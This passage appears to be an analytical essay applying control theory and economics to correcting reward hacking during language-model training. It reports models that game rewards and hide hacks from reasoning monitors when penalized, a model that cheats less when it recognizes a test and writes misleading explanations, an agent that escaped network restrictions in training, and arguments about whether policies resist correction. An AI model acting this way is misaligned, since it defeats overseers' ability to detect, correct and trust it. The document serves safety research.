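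Pausing training doesn't undo the updates made before anyone noticed the exploit. If the team stops the run for inspection every 50 updates, an exploit appears on average 25 updates before the next inspection. If that inspection catches it, the total delay is 61 updates, within the 72-update limit for this exploit. But if each inspection takes a day, stopping every 50 updates makes training take 29% longer, and stopping every ten would more than double the training time.

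### Saved checkpoints

A team can also undo some of the updates made before it noticed the exploit by returning to an earlier checkpoint, which training programs save regularly. To resume properly, the program needs the training algorithm's internal state and the run's position in the data as well as the policy. In the example, the policy saved 150 updates earlier would use the exploit in only about 0.13% of its outputs. The team would have to repeat those 150 updates, and it must repair the proxy first, or the exploit will return.

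Checkpoints also let a team try several repairs from the same starting point. It can train one copy with a weak penalty and another with a strong one, then continue with the better copy. A bather gets only one attempt with the water in the pipe. Testing copies takes extra computing power but makes overcorrection much less dangerous, because the team can discard a correction that went too far.

Wolf and colleagues' experiments support going back, since policies that restarted each round did better than those that continued from a damaged one.

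*Rollback* applies the same idea to a released model by replacing it with an earlier version. The company already knows how that version behaves, so it doesn't need to predict the correction's effect. But a rollback also removes the update's improvements, and it can only fix faults that the earlier version didn't have.

### Two pauses in 2026

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer will interrupt training. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause it announced in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that researchers were using smaller runs to test safeguards and gather evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI also expects staff to pause an activity if monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm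 is false.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a training environment got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to a Chinese newspaper report (北京商报, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). By November, OpenAI could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

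OpenAI made these pauses to improve security and monitoring and to gather evidence of alignment, not to repair a reward proxy. The alarms were designed for breaches, so an exploit that looks like a good answer might not set one off. The September incident has some bearing on proxies, though. According to 北京商报, the reward already penalized this kind of escape. OpenAI decided to abandon the run and start a new one with more alignment measures instead of correcting the policy partway through.

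### What a pause leaves running

Long pauses are expensive. OpenAI writes that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Competitors can also keep working during a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevent the behaviours that might require such a pause. Altman has discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. OpenAI nevertheless expects to pause again, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. A day's pause to repair a proxy would be far less expensive, but a team that finds a new exploit every week would have to pause every week.

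Pausing is also more complicated when training is asynchronous. If the team stops only the policy's updates, answers scored by the old proxy may still be queued when training resumes. The team then has to discard or rescore them, or the first updates will reinforce the exploit again. In Baldo and colleagues' experiments with Dynalize, the training data could be up to eight steps old, so leftover answers could weaken a repair for about eight updates.

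When a model learns from live users, customers keep receiving the version with the exploit even while updates are paused, so a delay of hours matters again. The team also can't find out how users will react to a repaired version until some of them have tried it. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which describes a system for this kind of training, suggests starting with users who have volunteered for experiments. This limits how many people a bad update can affect, but it also provides less feedback.

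A rollback also cannot undo what happened while a faulty model was in use. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how, during the GPT-4o episode, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it wrote them. Someone with a real disorder could have received the same reply before the rollback.

Users also change in response to a model. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and rebelled when it changed. The day after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI promised Plus subscribers that they could keep using GPT-4o (Willison, 2025). A company can restore a model's parameters from a saved checkpoint, but users' expectations will have changed since it was saved.

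## An optimizer that responds to its corrector

A policy in training changes in response to the people who correct it, and people who use a chatbot change in response to the chatbot. The water in a shower, by contrast, responds to the tap in the same way however often someone adjusts it. Economists encountered the problem of changing responses early because they try to stabilize economies made up of people who react to being steered.

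Goodhart's law comes from economics, as Maier and colleagues note, and Goodhart formulated it in 1975 to describe British monetary policy. The amount of money in the economy had followed interest rates fairly predictably, but the relation broke down when the authorities tried to use it for control.

### How well timed a correction must be

Badly timed corrections can do harm even if nobody reacts to them. Milton Friedman gave the exact condition in 1953, in *The Effects of a Full-Employment Policy on Economic Stability*. Let X be national income as it would be without a corrective policy, and let Y be the policy's effect. If ρ is the correlation between X and Y, the variance of actual income is

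σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρ·σ_X·σ_Y

The policy makes income steadier only if this is less than σ_X², which means

ρ < −σ_Y / (2σ_X)

A policy uncorrelated with the disturbance (ρ = 0) adds its own variance to the total. A policy as large as the disturbance reduces the total variance only if their correlation is below −0.5. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, that means the policy has to push against the disturbance more than two thirds of the time.

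Delay weakens the correlation between policy and income. Suppose income follows a sine wave with a period of 60 months, and the policy is its mirror image but arrives τ months late. The correlation is −cos(ωτ). A full-size policy helps only if the delay is under a sixth of a cycle, or 10 months. A half-size policy helps up to 12.6 months, and beyond 15 months a policy of any size does harm. At a delay of exactly 10 months, the best policy is half-size and removes only a quarter of the variance.

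The same arithmetic applies to irregular faults. Suppose a policy's fault would vary from week to week without repairs, and each repair responds to the fault of three weeks earlier. If the correlation between faults three weeks apart is 0.4, full-size repairs increase the variance by 20%, while repairs 40% as large reduce it by 16%.

Friedman's condition takes X as given, so it assumes that the disturbance is the same with or without the policy.

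### When people anticipate the correction

Robert Lucas attacked that kind of assumption in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Economists estimated how people respond to taxes or inflation from past data, then used the estimates to predict the effects of new policies. But people's past decisions depended on the policies they expected at the time. For example, unemployment had been lower in years of high inflation. If a government raises inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages, and the old relation no longer holds. The *Lucas critique* is that a new policy changes the relations that policymakers relied on when they chose it.

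Optimal control works backward from the last stage to find the best correction for every state that might arise. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) concluded that this method is valid if the present state depends only on the past, but not if people anticipate later corrections, because the present state then also depends on the corrections they expect.

In their example, it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, and the government announces that it won't build dams to protect any. But once there are enough houses, building the dams is the better choice. People foresee this, so they build the houses. Each government decision is the best available at the time, yet the result is worse than if the government had been unable to change its mind. Economists call this *time inconsistency*.

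A developer could face the same problem if it announced that it would discard any training run in which the policy tampered with its tests. Once training had run for months, patching the reward would be much cheaper than starting again. But the problem matters only if the policy can anticipate what the developer will do, as home builders can.

### Adaptation without foresight

A policy can also adapt to corrections without anticipating anything. Evolutionary biologists describe selection with the *Price equation*, which in its simplest form relates the change in a trait to how strongly the trait goes with success. For a policy whose training raises each answer's log-odds in proportion to its reward, it becomes

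rate of change of the trait's average = η · Cov(trait, reward)

where η is the speed of training. If the trait is an exploit with share s and a reward advantage a, the covariance is a·s·(1 − s). This gives the S-shaped curve that the invented exploit followed earlier.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on small language models. The reward depended on a hidden measure of each answer's quality, and the trait only tended to occur in better or worse answers. Traits became more common if they went with high quality and rarer if they went with low quality, and these changes closely matched the equation. A trait that occurred in none of the available answers could not change, however strong its link with reward.

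Selection can therefore occur even if the policy has no goals, as long as there are different answers to select from. It also depends only on current scores, which can lead to alignment collapse. An answer that would make a later repair of the reward proxy less likely gets no advantage from that effect unless it also scores well now.

A policy can respond to its correctors by switching to another exploit, escaping the sensor, pursuing the grader's approval in general, or behaving well only when someone checks. These responses require different amounts of foresight, and control theory handles some of them better than others.

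### Another exploit takes over

Suppose exploit A earns one point more than an honest answer and exploit B earns 0.8 points more. When A makes up 80% of answers and almost all the rest are honest, the average answer also earns about 0.8 points more than an honest one, so B has no advantage and doesn't spread. If the team repairs the proxy and A disappears, B earns about 0.8 points more than the average answer and can spread. If a one-point advantage doubles a rare exploit's share every 50 updates, as in the earlier example, B needs about 425 updates to grow from 0.1% of answers to 10%.

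A team that tracks only the total share of exploitation would see it fall and rise again, as if the team had overcorrected and then eased off too far. But the time until the second rise depends on how common B was and how much it earns, and repairing A sooner would only make B rise sooner. Labelling each exploit separately would show which of the two had caused the rise.

This kind of replacement happens in practice. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden faults. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for identifying a fault they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, but Rosu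 and Wang also had to include models without planted faults to keep false alarms rare. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model also had exploits of its own.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* why there is usually another exploit. A proxy compresses many qualities into one score, so very different answers, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, can score the same. They sort exploits into four ascending levels: exploiting surface features like length, faking reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests. They expect policies to move up these levels as optimization intensifies, though this is a hypothesis. The variety of exploits alone means that one number cannot represent the state of the plant.

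Control theory's natural reply is *adaptive control*, in which the controller estimates the plant's response while controlling it and adjusts its own gains. It suits a plant whose structure the designer knows but whose parameters are uncertain or slowly changing. A new exploit changes the structure, so the estimates from exploit A are of little use for exploit B.

Adaptive controllers can also destabilize a plant that a fixed controller would handle easily. Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein (1985) demonstrated this in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Their plant was mostly a lag of one second, with much faster dynamics that the design ignored. The right feedback gain was 1, and the loop would have remained stable up to about 17. The stability proofs for the adaptive rules of the time assumed that the model's structure was exactly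 right. With a small persistent disturbance, the error never reached zero, so the rule kept raising the gain until it passed the limit and the loop went unstable.

A team that strengthens a penalty whenever a check finds any exploitation could drift in the same way. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the reading never falls below 1%, and a rule with a 0.5% target would keep raising the penalty forever. Engineers address this by stopping adaptation when the error is no larger than the noise, and by capping the gain. Both remedies would work here, although neither would help find exploit B.

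### A penalty on what the sensor reads

Many reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer and often mention the shortcuts they take. The written reasoning is therefore a useful sensor, as long as training doesn't reward the policy for changing what the sensor reads.

Google discovered what happens otherwise by accident. In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes its figures:

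| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the solution features track the number of hacks, the run ended with about four times as many silent hacks as at the start, and only 10% fewer open ones. Someone who watched the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the real error grew. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

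Blind selection is enough to explain this. About one hack in nine was silent at the start, so the penalty only had to select for behaviour the policy already produced.

Earlier work had reported the same finding. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model for suspicious reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intent while continuing to hack. In other experiments the paper cites, policies wrote exploits too subtle for a judge to notice or impersonated the judge.

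Robust control offers a partial answer, because a loop with more gain than it needs can still work if its sensor gets somewhat worse. If people correct only the exploitation they can see, the gain falls in proportion to the visible share. In Google's run, the visible share fell from 88.8% to 63.6% of hacks, which would cut the gain by 28%.

Whether the loop can tolerate such a cut depends on the exploit's growth rate multiplied by the correction delay. When that product is 0.8, a 28% cut always leaves the correction too weak to stop the exploit from spreading. When it is 0.5, the gain can fall by up to 60% from the top of the workable range, and when it is 0.1, by more than 90%. A shorter delay therefore makes the loop more tolerant of a bad sensor as well as less prone to overcorrection.

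This protection lasts only if the deterioration has a limit. A penalty based on the sensor keeps lowering the visible share as long as training continues, and nobody can predict how far it will fall.

Hu and colleagues remove that pressure. In their method, GRAFT, a monitor flags answers that contain a hack, and the program lets those answers change only a separate set of parameters, called an adapter, which the researchers delete after training. The program doesn't penalize flagged answers, so a detected hack receives the same reward as an undetected one, and the reward doesn't favour hacks that escape the monitor. Deleting the adapter can also remove hacks the monitor missed, presumably because the adapter has learned the general habit of hacking. The policy still learned the intended task. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors, so the method may not carry over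 to larger models.

Another option is a sensor that reads the policy's internal state. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time. Such probes would help a team whose policy hacks silently. But penalizing the policy whenever the probe fires would put the new sensor under the same optimization pressure as the old one.

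### Policies that pursue the grader's approval

A policy may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning any single exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a model for a random odd number, while a stray block of data describes a grader that prefers even numbers. The model reasons that it should please the grader and answers 4.

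Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency by changing what models believe. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward a certain coding style and users or developers prefer its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference between how often the two copies use the style:

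grader gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 60 percentage points. The opposing authority matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might behave as if users shared it.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. It stayed small when the articles put two other authorities in conflict.

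The researchers then had the articles describe graders that either reward honest failure or reward completing a task at any cost. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't finish the task without it. The choice of articles barely affected the early checkpoint's honesty but strongly affected the late checkpoint's.

The measure also gave the expected results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. Training a version of gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points.

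It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

One possible cause is more varied training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for how training makes traits more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. In an invented example, each environment has its own exploit with an advantage of 1, while studying the grader has an advantage of 0.5 but works everywhere. If all the training is in one environment, its exploit spreads twice as fast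 as studying the grader. If the same amount of training is spread over 20 environments, each exploit gets a twentieth of the practice, so studying the grader spreads ten times as fast as any of them.

Reward-seeking requires a policy that can represent its grader, but not one that plans ahead. Selection can strengthen reward-seeking without foresight, as it can any other rewarded habit. Once a policy seeks reward, though, the Lucas critique applies in full. The invented articles changed the models' behaviour without any new rewards, much as announcing an economic policy can change prices before it takes effect. What developers publish about their training methods may end up in later training data and have a similar influence.

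Such a policy could follow a repair to the proxy as soon as it learned of the grader's new preference, without hundreds of updates to unlearn a habit. This would help the team making the repair by shortening the correction delay, but the policy would follow the repair only where it expected grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that training such a policy against bad behaviour might change only its beliefs about what earns reward.

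An adaptive controller would estimate the optimizer's response from graded answers, and that estimate would be wrong for ungraded ones. A robust controller would need a bound on the difference between the two responses, and the grader gap is at least a step toward measuring that difference.

### Good behaviour during checks

If a policy behaves differently when someone is checking, whoever corrects it also has to consider the timing and appearance of the checks. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 provides early evidence of such behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, LessWrong) reports that, in an environment that made cheating tempting, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% and 53%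 of attempts, respectively.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the line was an unusually obvious hint. The same post shows how such a sensor can mislead. Graders had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first took the flags for a bug. The explanations gave different numbers from those in the code.

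*Inspection games*, which grew out of the study of arms control, analyse this kind of contest. Suppose an exploit gains g if nobody checks the answer and costs L if somebody does. If a fraction q of answers is checked, the exploit's average gain is (1 − q)·g − q·L, which is negative when

q > g / (g + L)

With a penalty nine times the gain, checking just over 10% of answers is enough. The policy doesn't need any information about the rate, because training responds to the average reward.

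The team has to check more answers if the policy can recognize checks. Suppose it recognizes 80% of them and avoids the exploit in those. Only the remaining 20% of checks can then penalize the exploit, so the team has to check about 36% of answers. If the policy recognizes every check, no rate below 100% is enough. The policy doesn't need foresight to learn this behaviour, because training that penalizes an exploit only when some cue is present will favour avoiding the exploit when that cue is present.

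The inspectors' own behaviour can cause a second problem. Let c be the cost of a check and h the harm it prevents when it finds an exploit. Inspectors who weigh each check separately stop checking when the exploit's share falls below c/h and start again when it rises above c/h. If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the exploit's share at the balance point is exactly c/h. A heavier penalty lets the inspectors check less often but doesn't reduce this share.

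If both sides adjust gradually, they circle around this balance point. Inspectors check less often while the exploit is rare, the exploit spreads while checks are rare, and inspectors then check more often. Near the balance point, this cycle follows the same equations as the oscillating penalty weight, so any delay makes the swings grow. A policy that adapts to its inspectors can therefore produce delay-induced oscillation even if repairs work instantly.

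The game-theoretic solution is for the team to commit to a checking rate a little above the threshold and keep it there after the exploit has disappeared. The team then stops contributing to the cycle, because its checking rate no longer responds to the exploit. Kydland and Prescott's problem applies here too, since months of checks that find nothing look like a waste of money and tempt the team to cut back. A rule that only senior staff can change, or a contract with outside inspectors, would make the commitment easier to keep.

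### Would a policy resist correction?

None of these adaptations involves actively resisting correctors, but Maier and colleagues also expect such resistance. They reason that restrictions rule out some of the ways a system could perform well, so optimization favours resisting those restrictions even before anyone attempts a correction.

Selection supports part of this argument. A policy that gets around a restriction during a task may score higher, and training will then strengthen the habit. Resisting a repair that hasn't happened yet earns no extra reward at the time, so training wouldn't strengthen it in the same way. The policy would have to foresee the repair, prefer that it not happen, and know of some way to act against it.

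Millidge answers that a mostly aligned system would lack that preference. If its goals are close to its developers' and it values their oversight, it has little to lose from a correction and may gain from it. Even frequent errors could then be harmless in the long run, because each round of training would start from a policy that accepts the next correction.

This claim is about starting points, much like Stein's observation that a controller of limited strength can stabilize an unstable plant only from small errors. It is plausible for current models, whose misbehaviour is mostly crude. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding answers to tests and playing down problems as typical examples. It describes the misalignment behind them as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly similar to a motive to score well.

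It is hard to know whether a given policy is close enough. Two policies can behave identically in every test they recognize, even if one accepts correction because it shares its developers' aims and the other because graders reward acceptance. The results for o3 suggest that a team may have the best chance of telling them apart early in training, when beliefs about the grader made little difference to the model's honesty. If the grader gap starts to grow at some checkpoint, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint and change the reward from there, without relying on the later policy's cooperation.
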